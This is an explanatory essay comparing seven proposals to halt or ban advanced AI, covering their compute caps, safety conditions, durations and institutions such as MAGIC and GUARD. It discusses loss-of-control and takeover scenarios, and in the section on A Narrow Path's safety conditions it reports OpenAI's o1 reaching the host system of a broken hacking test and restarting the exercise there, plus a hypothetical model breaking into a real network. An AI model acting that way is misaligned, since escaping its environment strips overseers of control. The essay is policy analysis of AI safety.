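# A Narrow Path and other proposals to halt or ban advanced AI

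## The seven proposals, their authors and their reasons

Since March 2023, a number of researchers and campaigners have asked AI companies and governments to stop developing the most capable kinds of artificial intelligence. They want to prevent a machine that outclasses people at nearly everything and that nobody can control, but they are mostly content for software that reads medical scans or plays chess to go on improving. *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, is one of the more detailed attempts to work out how a halt would function. The six other proposals, dating from March 2023 to October 2025, often call for stopping different things, and for different reasons.

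Superintelligence, which most of these authors would forbid, is AI that far exceeds all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Developers train such systems by having a computer repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOPs it uses. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule, licence or ban applies.

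### Three proposals of 2023

The first of the seven proposals is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

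The signatories gave their reasons as questions. They asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. They said unelected technology executives should not make such choices for everybody, and complained that laboratories were racing one another to build systems that their own creators could not understand or reliably control. The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction".

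Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for some twenty years, refused to sign the letter and explained why in TIME on 29 March. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he believed they understated the danger and were "asking for too little to solve it". The letter focused on "human-competitive" intelligence, while Yudkowsky worried about what comes after it and thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. He also considered six months far too short. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first notion of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and by his rough estimate, making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half that long.

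His own argument for stopping is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, or how to read its values from the enormous arrays of numbers that training produces. An AI that did not care about people could kill them without hating them, because it would have other uses for the atoms they are made of. He argued that humans would lose a conflict with it as surely as the eleventh century would lose a war with the twenty-first. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure here to learn from it. He therefore wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is that literally everyone on Earth dies.

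Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. In this magazine article, he asserts several steps of his argument more than he defends them. The argument depends mostly on the claim that an AI would by default be indifferent to people, to which he gives a few sentences. In a note of 31 March, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

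The third text, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is a policy paper published in October 2023. It proposed that a single international facility should do all the world's advanced AI development, while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. Like Yudkowsky, Hausenloy and colleagues feared an existential threat, but their argument was more procedural. Other governance schemes of the time relied on auditing a system after its developers had built it, which could be too late if the system gained dangerous abilities quickly during training. Governments regulate biological weapons before anybody engineers one, and Hausenloy and colleagues wanted them to do the same with AI. They conceded that AGI has no agreed definition and that some people use the term to mean superintelligence. They also set aside the question of whether a moratorium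 was politically feasible.

### Four proposals of 2024 and 2025

PauseAI is a protest movement, and its text is a campaign platform that it revises from time to time. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risk, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The version of 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024) demanded a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The 2023 letter had used the same threshold a year and a half earlier. Four months after the October version, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from the headline and asked for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems.

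The group's first reason is that controlling such systems may prove impossible, in which case nobody should ever train them. Its second is that even a controllable superintelligence would be too powerful for any one company or country to own. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of the movement's organisers, da Rui and Fournes, describe the pause as a tool and say they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged. They chose it partly because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". They leave the drafting of policy to other organisations, including ControlAI.

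ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* appeared in the same month as PauseAI's 2024 text but is written for policymakers who want to know which laws and institutions to create. Its central demand is that nobody should build superintelligence for at least twenty years, because no one knows how to control an AI vastly more powerful than humans, and building one would put the species at risk of extinction. ControlAI's staff mostly take that risk as a premise and ask what response would be large enough to meet it. A reader who doubts the premise will find better arguments for it in Yudkowsky's article or in the essay that came next. The plan's last phase concerns the science people would need to build transformative systems and stay in charge of them, so the plan does not oppose powerful AI permanently.

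*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues over some sixty pages that governments should close the "gates" to AGI as well as to superintelligence, and that developers should build controllable tools instead. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, published the essay on 5 March 2025. He warns that a handful of giant companies could absorb much of the economy, and that AI could replace most cognitive work faster than institutions can adapt and make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. He also thinks a state might go to war if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Aguirre treats loss of control as close to inherent in the technology, because a system with goals and abilities beyond our own would be a second species on Earth and would in time replace humans. He argues that companies and countries misjudge what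 they would gain from AGI, since it would absorb power rather than grant it to whoever built it.

The Future of Life Institute released the last proposal, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. A short preamble gives the reasons, starting with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, then losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and finally national security and "potential human extinction".

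### How far the reasons differ

If engineers learned how to make a superintelligence do exactly what its owners intend, most of Yudkowsky's case would no longer apply, since he grants that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself. The same is true of most of the case in *A Narrow Path*. Aguirre's case would still hold, because he says many of his risks remain even if AI reliably does what people want. A perfectly obedient system could still concentrate power or start an arms race. The 2023 letter's concerns about job losses and propaganda would also remain. PauseAI's case would be only partly resolved, because it sets separate conditions for safety and democratic control.

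Of the seven proposals, the 2025 statement is open to people whose views are furthest from Yudkowsky's. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched, but who does not want a machine to make human work worthless, can readily sign it. That probably helps explain who signed, but it also means that one cannot tell from a signature which danger the signatory had in mind.

The seven proposals are not independent judgements. Five of them come from two small circles of people, so their agreement counts for less than it would among strangers. Andrea Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC paper while working at the AI company Conjecture, and co-wrote *A Narrow Path* a year later. The podcast episode *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* introduces him as the founder and executive director of ControlAI. He also worked on a draft treaty, which his collaborator presented in *An international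 treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Three more of the seven are connected to the Future of Life Institute: the 2023 letter, which the institute issued and Aguirre organised; Aguirre's later essay, earlier versions of which were titled *Close the Gates*; and the 2025 statement, which the institute organised. Yudkowsky and PauseAI are outside both circles, though PauseAI's use of GPT-4 as a yardstick suggests that one of the circles influenced it.

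### Reception

By 31 March, the Future of Life Institute had counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the 2023 letter's signatories. In the set of answers that gave those figures, it also admitted that someone had maliciously added the names of people who had not signed. Six months after the letter, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the total at more than 30,000. The total on the letter's page has since reached 31,810, so almost all the signatories signed in the first six months.

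The laboratories did not pause. OpenAI kept developing newer models, Meta and Amazon moved resources into the race, and in September Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun. Elon Musk, its best-known signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July (Fortune, 2023). The White House did obtain voluntary safety commitments from company heads, but Aguirre dismissed them as "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

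Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies in an interview with The Guardian (2023). He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask for one, though in March the institute had described a pause by the racing companies as its "central hope". He has a better claim to success on the more modest aim. Axios credited the letter with helping to normalise the open expression of deep fears about AI, though GPT-4 itself must have contributed. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" and thought its authors had lost the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do.

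The 2025 statement had more than 15,000 signatures on the day of its release and almost 65,000 within weeks, when the Future of Life Institute sent out its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The statement's website at one point showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The latest figure is 134,015, displayed on the institute's main site in or after March 2026. The signatories include Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

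The institute released a national US poll alongside the statement. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now bears a 2026 date, reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. It also reports that 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. These results call for some caution because the release paraphrases the questions and gives no sample size, and answers about an unfamiliar technology can depend heavily on the wording. Tegmark certainly overstated the result when he announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He could reach that figure only by counting everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure or wanted only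 some regulation.

People who broadly share the institute's fears have disagreed about whether such texts help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, declined to sign the 2023 letter but was glad at the time that it existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He signed the 2025 statement, which he reads as a declaration of shared belief and not as a policy. Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", even though the statement calls for a "prohibition".

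The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to this looseness. He argued that any real version of the policy would be much less appealing to sign, and he could not see how existing research would continue under a rule that forbids superintelligence until somebody proves it safe. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

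## What each proposal would forbid

Ball and Tegmark debated whether anyone can write a workable rule against AI that does not exist yet. Most of the seven proposals avoid this problem by forbidding something a regulator can check in advance, usually a very large training run. Aguirre also restricts AI that combines certain traits, and the 2025 statement only names the kind of AI that nobody may build. *A Narrow Path* uses all three approaches.

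### Limits on the size of a training run

A compute threshold is a convenient starting point for a rule because developers know roughly how much computation a training run will need before they start it, and more computation has tended to produce more capable models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most of them use such a threshold. They describe it as a filter for picking out models that deserve closer inspection. The proposals for a halt instead prohibit training runs above the threshold.

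The 2023 letter sets no numerical limit. "More powerful than GPT-4" could mean more computation or more ability, and OpenAI had kept the model's training compute secret, so outsiders could not have known exactly where the limit was. Yudkowsky also gave no number for the ceiling he wanted, which governments would lower over the years as training methods became more efficient.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested starting their moratorium at 10^24 FLOP. They would also set a lower "Frontier" threshold, above which national authorities would allow work but monitor and audit it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, kept the 10^24 figure and put the lower threshold at 10^21. Above the higher threshold, states that signed his draft would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, by armies as well as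 companies. Read literally, that would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers mostly train with less precise arithmetic, so companies could have argued that the limits didn't cover their training runs.

Miotti (2025) argues for a cap of 10^24 in *Taking control*, a paper he first wrote for the British AI Safety Summit of 2023. He puts this at about the size of ChatGPT, and points out that existing models already did very well in professional exams, that some experts expected AGI within a few years, and that most AI development needs far less computation. These are decent reasons for a low cap, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about equally well.

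PauseAI's October 2024 proposal would ban training any general system that meets at least one of three tests, unless its developers can guarantee that it is safe. The tests are having more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), using more than 10^25 FLOP in training, and having expected abilities beyond GPT-4's. The last test could catch a small but capable model that the others miss. However, it depends on a forecast, and Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI admits this test may be hard to enforce. The proposal would still allow narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

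Aguirre's limits are much higher. In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, more than anyone had used to train a model when he published the proposal in March 2025. He would also limit the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, because people would struggle to supervise an AI that thinks far faster than they do. He roughly equates that speed to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at once. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

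Under the counting rules in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, a small model trained on the output of a large one inherits the large one's compute total, so a company could not get around the cap by training a large model and releasing only the small one. Fine-tuning also counts toward the total, but failed attempts that a person decided to discard do not.

The numerical caps therefore differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest would have banned products already on sale, while the loosest would have banned nothing that existed at the time. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and that President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10^26. Both thresholds trigger duties rather than bans. MAGIC's prohibition starts at a tenth of the EU threshold.

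### Limits on the kind of system

Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is imprecise, since compute is a proxy for ability and ability is a proxy for danger. He thinks a cap probably would not prevent an AGI capable of serious disruption unless governments set it quite low, so he also considers a system's characteristics.

Aguirre defines full AGI as AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. A system is highly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It is highly general if it handles many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for, and highly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. He classes GPT-4 as only general, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as only intelligent.

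He uses the name Tool AI for systems outside the overlap of all three. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AI, including faster medical research, because biologists with powerful tools can do the work of an artificial biologist. He admits that cures would take longer to arrive and that tools can be dangerous, though he compares the danger to that of a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. If a tool acts on its own, he wants its developer to estimate the probability that it will exceed its limits and to justify the estimate.

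The essay calls for preventing AGI, but Aguirre's draft rules do not quite ban it. A system with two of the three traits would need registration before training and independent audits before release. A system with all three would need advance approval of its safety plan, then a case guaranteeing, among other things, that people can control it and switch it off. Its developers would also be liable for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault, and negligent executives could face criminal charges. Aguirre hopes these penalties will persuade companies not to build AGI. He would ban only systems that exceed the compute caps.

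The 2025 statement has no such mechanisms. It forbids superintelligence and leaves the technical definition to others. Miotti's draft treaty contains a similar clause alongside its compute thresholds, prohibiting AGI and superintelligence by name. The advantage of such a ban is that better algorithms cannot erode it, since it would still cover a superintelligence that ran on a laptop. But a regulator would need to recognise a superintelligence before it was finished. Miotti explains why this is hard in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Developers can predict that a larger model will be better overall, but not at what size it will start to persuade people or write code as well as a professional. No one has a unit for measuring intelligence comparable to the degree for temperature.

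### A Narrow Path's safety conditions

In the same interview, Miotti calls compute the best proxy available but says policy should not rely on it alone. *A Narrow Path* accordingly includes several prohibitions that limit what AI of any size may do or be.

A Narrow Path forbids AIs that improve other AIs. Miotti argues that any other limit on AI is of little use if a system can make itself or its successor powerful enough to escape it, and that people could not follow improvements made at machine speed. Since a ban on all software that improves software would be absurd, ControlAI restricts the rule to "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand, such as large language models. The rule would stop GPT-4 from contributing considerably to the development of GPT-5, but it would allow an AI to transcribe a meeting at OpenAI or help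 Nvidia design chips. Asked in an interview about a researcher who uses a language model to write some code, Miotti was less definite and said that courts would have to settle borderline cases.

The plan also forbids AIs that can break out of their environment. Miotti's example comes from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024, which included a hacking exercise that turned out to be broken. The model got into the system running the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved the problem there. It never left OpenAI's server, so whether it broke out is debatable, and Miotti would have outside inspectors decide. Developers would have to show that their models cannot escape, and a model should not exist if its developers can neither remove the ability nor contain it.

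Miotti would also ban unbounded AIs. He wants developers to be able to say, before release, what their system will be unable to do, much as an engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. This is easy enough for a program that looks for tumours in scans. For a general system, the developer would have to rule out particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, perhaps by showing that the model had never learned any chemistry. Miotti believes this is possible in principle but says that nobody has done it. If strictly applied, this condition alone could keep every general chatbot off the market.

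Finally, developers would need licences tied to the amount of computation they use. As a backstop, the plan would restrict models that could do the job of a human remote worker, even if training them took little computation.

Aguirre says in a note to his essay that it would be wise to forbid a very similar list of systems: those that replicate, improve themselves autonomously or aim to escape. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, though he expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

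### One model under seven proposals

Suppose a company wants to train a general language model with 5×10^25 FLOP.

| Proposal | Where the line falls | Could the company train it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Probably not, for six months |
| Yudkowsky | A ceiling with no figure | Almost certainly not |
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | 10^24 FLOP | No |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's | Not without a guarantee of safety |
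| *A Narrow Path* | Safety conditions, and licences tied to compute | Only with a licence, and if it meets every condition |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second, with tiers below | Yes, with conditions |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Yes, unless it would be superintelligent |

The model's training compute is fifty times MAGIC's limit but a twentieth of what Aguirre allows. It might also avoid his stricter liability, because he would exempt models below a compute threshold set at least ten times lower than his caps. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt this model. The company would still have to report the training run, and would need advance approval if it expected the model to combine all three of the traits he names.

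If the company used the same amount of computation to train a model that predicts protein shapes, PauseAI would not object, and Aguirre would require nothing before training. MAGIC's cap would still apply because it depends only on the amount of computation, even though Hausenloy and colleagues want narrow AI to flourish.

### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A compute cap blocks an ability only while that ability requires more computation than the cap allows. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a system that would need ten times the permitted amount today will fit under the cap after log 10 / log 3 years, or about 2.1. A system that would need a hundred times the permitted amount will fit after about 4.2 years.

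Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the tenfold margin would stretch to 2.5 years. Image recognition is an imperfect guide to large language models, but he says that if the most capable systems improved at the same rate, a cap would not stay useful for long.

Under a plan meant to last twenty years, a government that wanted to keep the same abilities out of reach would have to lower its cap by a factor of about 90 million at 2.5-fold a year, or nearly 3.5 billion at threefold. At the faster rate, MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 3×10^14 FLOP, which a good graphics card can perform in seconds or minutes. Neither rate is likely to continue for two decades, but even a much slower one would eventually make the cap apply to home computers.

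Developers can also improve a model's performance after training it. Miotti notes that o1 gained much of its ability by spending more computation on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover. Aguirre's cap accounts for this better because it adds the computation used to produce an answer to the computation used to train the model.

The usual remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Miotti's draft treaty would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and Aguirre would let an international agency move the cap in either direction. PauseAI would target the advances that make training cheaper, because it worries that a potential superintelligence might one day cost a few thousand dollars to train. It suggests limiting improvements in computer chips and restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, by means like those governments use against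 illegal pornography. These measures follow logically from the worry, but they would restrict much more ordinary research than a cap on a few huge training runs would.

### The safety conditions in practice

*A Narrow Path*'s rule against AIs improving AIs is partly a defence against this erosion, since AI that does research can find the better algorithms. In 2024 Miotti acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI were using their current models to speed up work on the next ones, and he described the practice as a spectrum. The leading laboratories have since gone much further, and AI now writes most of their code.

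Aguirre expects runaway growth in AI abilities once AI systems are as competent at AI research as human researchers, and in March 2025 he thought this growth had arguably begun. Even a much milder speed-up in algorithmic progress would exhaust the margins calculated above sooner.

When ControlAI published the plan, one critic objected that the self-improvement rule was not worth including. He thought it addressed few dangers that the other conditions missed, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems limits the rule's burden because it excludes handwritten software, and therefore most software. Another reader pointed out that the definition still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other AI system that people find useful.

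The reply answers the worry about ordinary programmers, but it does not help the AI companies, whose engineers use found systems all day. The rule would hinder them far more now than it would have in 2024, but the complaint that it guards against little has also become less convincing. A softer version might let AI improve AI as long as people approve each step, but an engineer who clicks "accept" on code that he has not read has approved it in some sense. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the product of a workshop with twenty participants, acknowledges that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve.

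The condition on breakouts would be awkward to apply when the developer had made a mistake. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking ability and tells it that every computer it can reach is simulated, but accidentally leaves it connected to the internet. The model then breaks into a real business's network.

The company left this model a way out of its environment, so strictly speaking the model did not break out. An inspector applying *A Narrow Path* would probably blame the company first, for failing to build an environment that could contain it. But the plan forbids systems that are able to break out, even if they never do, and a model that can get into someone else's network may well be able to get out of its own. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the plan would not stop other AI development, and that most labour could still be automated without superintelligence. That was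 easier to believe in 2024. A government that adopted the conditions today would first have to withdraw some of the leading models, or accept much weaker proof of their limits than ControlAI asks for.

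## How long the halt lasts, what ends it and who may still build

Only the 2023 letter and *A Narrow Path* give a figure for how long the halt should last. Most of the other five proposals rely on an ending condition, which must be met before anyone may lift the halt.

### Who would declare a halt over

The letter's signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They said developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, but they did not specify who must be confident.

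Yudkowsky's article proposes an indefinite halt and gives no condition for ending it, though indefinite need not mean permanent. A later draft treaty from the institute he co-founded, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, a delay of "potentially decades". Yudkowsky wrote that if he were free to set the rules, he might make an exception for AIs that learn only biology, never see text from the internet and cannot talk or plan, but he would drop it if it complicated matters.

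PauseAI would have an international agency approve large training runs, so that agency would judge whether PauseAI's safety condition has been met. Choosing who should judge the other condition, democratic control, is harder because engineers can't determine whether it has been met.

Aguirre would keep the halt in place until developers can guarantee security. An international agency could then raise the compute cap if its member states agreed and the guarantees came close to proof. This is the clearest answer among the seven proposals, although companies in some member states would probably press their governments for a higher cap.

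A pollster could measure the 2025 statement's conditions, at least roughly, but the statement does not specify what share of scientists makes a broad consensus or which countries' publics have to agree. A consensus would also show only what scientists believe, and they could all be wrong.

Naming a judge would not take much text. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty proposal gives an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. But those institutes would decide when to start a pause, which is easier than deciding that one can safely end.

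| Proposal | Length | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | At least six months | Confidence in good effects and manageable risks | Not named |
| Yudkowsky | Indefinite | No condition given | Not named |
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | No end date | Proof of safety, for the consortium's own work | Not named |
| PauseAI | No figure | Knowing how to build safely and keep democratic control | An international agency, for safety |
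| *A Narrow Path* | At least twenty years | Progress through three phases | Not named in ControlAI's summary |
| Aguirre | No figure | A guarantee of security | An international agency and its member states |
| 2025 statement | No figure | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not named |

### Why twenty years

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the figure is a "forcing function". Policy proposals tend to stay vague, and having to meet a number makes their writers check whether all the measures together would prevent superintelligence from being built for that long. He compares this to working through a mathematical proof rather than having a general feeling that the measures would help.

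A halt of five or fifty years would force the same check. Miotti chose twenty because governments are slow, a new science and new institutions take a long time to build, and people habitually underestimate how long big projects take. He thinks a determined effort could finish sooner, but he wants a margin because missing the deadline could be fatal.

His forecast is a better reason than any of these. In 2024 he expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years. He took the low end from a blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and the high end allowed for a slowdown in which developers would have to rely on better algorithms. A five-year plan could therefore appear to work only because superintelligence would have taken longer than that anyway. On his forecast, a twenty-year plan has to keep working for at least five years after somebody would otherwise have built it.

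So the twenty-year figure describes how strong the measures must be, not when they expire. Miotti agreed when the interviewer suggested that the ban should in principle last as long as the problems do, and that twenty years gives people something to rally around.

### The three phases

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws and set up institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that neither rogue developers nor rivalry between states undermines the national measures. In Phase 2, Flourishing, people develop the science needed to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

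Phase 0 depends partly on Phase 1. Miotti expects a country that restrains its own developers while others rush ahead to start questioning whether the restraint is worthwhile. If he is right, the laws of Phase 0 will not last twenty years unless Phase 1 succeeds, and nobody could confirm that Phase 0 had worked until Phase 1 was well under way.

Phase 2 depends on learning to measure intelligence. Miotti's model is the history of measuring temperature, which began with people putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot and writing down the difference. Government institutes could start just as crudely, by giving AIs the same work as human remote workers and recording where the AIs fail. Once the science matured, engineers could find the level of intelligence at which an AI could overpower people, subtract a safety margin and build AIs up to the resulting limit.

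This is the closest the plan comes to a condition for ending the halt, but meeting it would not end the ban on superintelligence. Miotti says the goal of the phase is transformative AI and "not super intelligence". One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought a further phase should be devoted to making humans more intelligent.

### MAGIC

Under the MAGIC proposal, which Miotti co-wrote, one laboratory could train models above the compute threshold while everyone else stopped. Hausenloy and colleagues describe this laboratory as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

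The paper's precedents for an exclusive laboratory are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, a fusion reactor in France that no single country could afford to copy. The comparison is weak because, by an estimate in the paper's notes, perhaps thirty actors could already assemble enough chips for a leading model. MAGIC's monopoly would therefore have to come from law. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the monopoly would also fail if advanced models became small and cheap to train.

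MAGIC's scientists would begin by trying to build provably safe systems that match the abilities of models at the level of GPT-4, rather than scaling those models up. If that worked, they would slowly make the safe systems more capable; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. GPT-4 is now far behind the models on sale, so a MAGIC founded today would have to choose between a much more dangerous starting point and one of little interest to its members.

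Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that safer designs exist. Their argument from first principles is that humans are human-level systems and have not wiped out humanity. They also note that if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller opaque network, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest networks and make them much stronger. They therefore propose vetting results before sharing them, even with member countries.

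MAGIC would therefore need tight security. It would sit in a neutral country such as Singapore, with no connection to the internet. Its scientists would accept background checks, "lifestyle monitoring", a ban on similar work after they left and the threat of prison for leaks. As evidence that secrets can be kept, the paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies infiltrated the project. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single secretive site could slow safety research, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a less secure alternative.

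Finally, MAGIC would be collective. The United States and China might found it, but any country could join and share the benefits. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, and general-purpose systems would follow if MAGIC's work were "deemed to be sufficiently safe". The paper does not say who would decide this. Open membership makes secrets harder to keep, so few scientists would take part in the most advanced research, even though many countries would take part in the moratorium.

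Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoriums and build a treaty on them. That is reasonable in an eight-page paper about designing an institution, but it means they hardly discuss why a country in the lead would give up its advantage to a shared laboratory.

### What Miotti changed in GUARD

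Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* includes an equivalent laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Miotti kept the basic arrangement, in which a heavily guarded international laboratory does research that private companies may not do, and member countries receive the results once the laboratory has proved them safe.

The 2023 MAGIC proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues centres on a laboratory and leaves member states to check on one another. A Narrow Path, published by ControlAI in 2024, makes its laboratory, GUARD, one of several institutions and gives the monitoring to a separate international commission. GUARD's monopoly is also narrower. Under MAGIC, nobody else could train anything above 10^24 FLOP, whereas A Narrow Path would license companies to do some large training runs.

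The goal has changed too. MAGIC would keep making its models more capable for as long as it could prove them safe, with no stated upper limit. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti says GUARD would build transformative AI that is in many ways like AlphaFold, but for most of chemistry and biology. It would not be a general agent that acts on its own. He expects even this to be dangerous in the wrong hands, because a tool that designs medicines could help someone design a pathogen. GUARD might therefore release some results only to governments.

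The MAGIC paper already treated shared benefits as a reason for states to join. Miotti adds that a government that badly wants advanced AI could put its effort into GUARD, the joint laboratory, when it might otherwise race ahead alone and build superintelligence, perhaps by accident.

### The dispute over exempt projects

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty did not mention MAGIC, and one commenter was glad. The commenter argued that the reason for a compute cap, that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, applies equally to OpenAI, the American military and an international body. If the threshold is so low that crossing it is surely harmless, countries will want to cross it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that crossing it might be fatal, the same danger applies to MAGIC. The commenter also thought a total ban would be easier to defend in public, since people can more readily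 accept a ban that applies to everyone than one that exempts somebody else.

A defender could answer that the danger probably does not rise suddenly at the threshold. A laboratory without competitors could go slightly beyond it, test the result and then wait for years, which no company in a race could do. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that MAGIC's staff monitor a model throughout training and stop the run at any sign of dangerous abilities.

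This only helps if the danger becomes apparent in time. Miotti complains that developers are still discovering what a model can do a year after testing it. The science that might solve this problem comes in Phase 2 of his plan, but GUARD would open in Phase 1.

The argument about outlets does not address the objection either, because it gives a reason to think states would keep to the agreement, while the commenter was worried about what might happen inside the laboratory. Both may be right, in which case an exempt project would make a halt last longer but also make a disaster during it more likely. A laboratory that only studied existing models and how to measure them would be much safer, but it would give governments less reason to join.

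One reader of *A Narrow Path* wanted to let GUARD sell shares and subscriptions so that the industry would be more willing to accept the plan. That would bring back some of the commercial pressure that an exempt project is supposed to avoid.

### What builds up during a halt

A ban on large training runs does not stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. Both would accumulate, and whoever trained the first large model after the halt could use them all at once.

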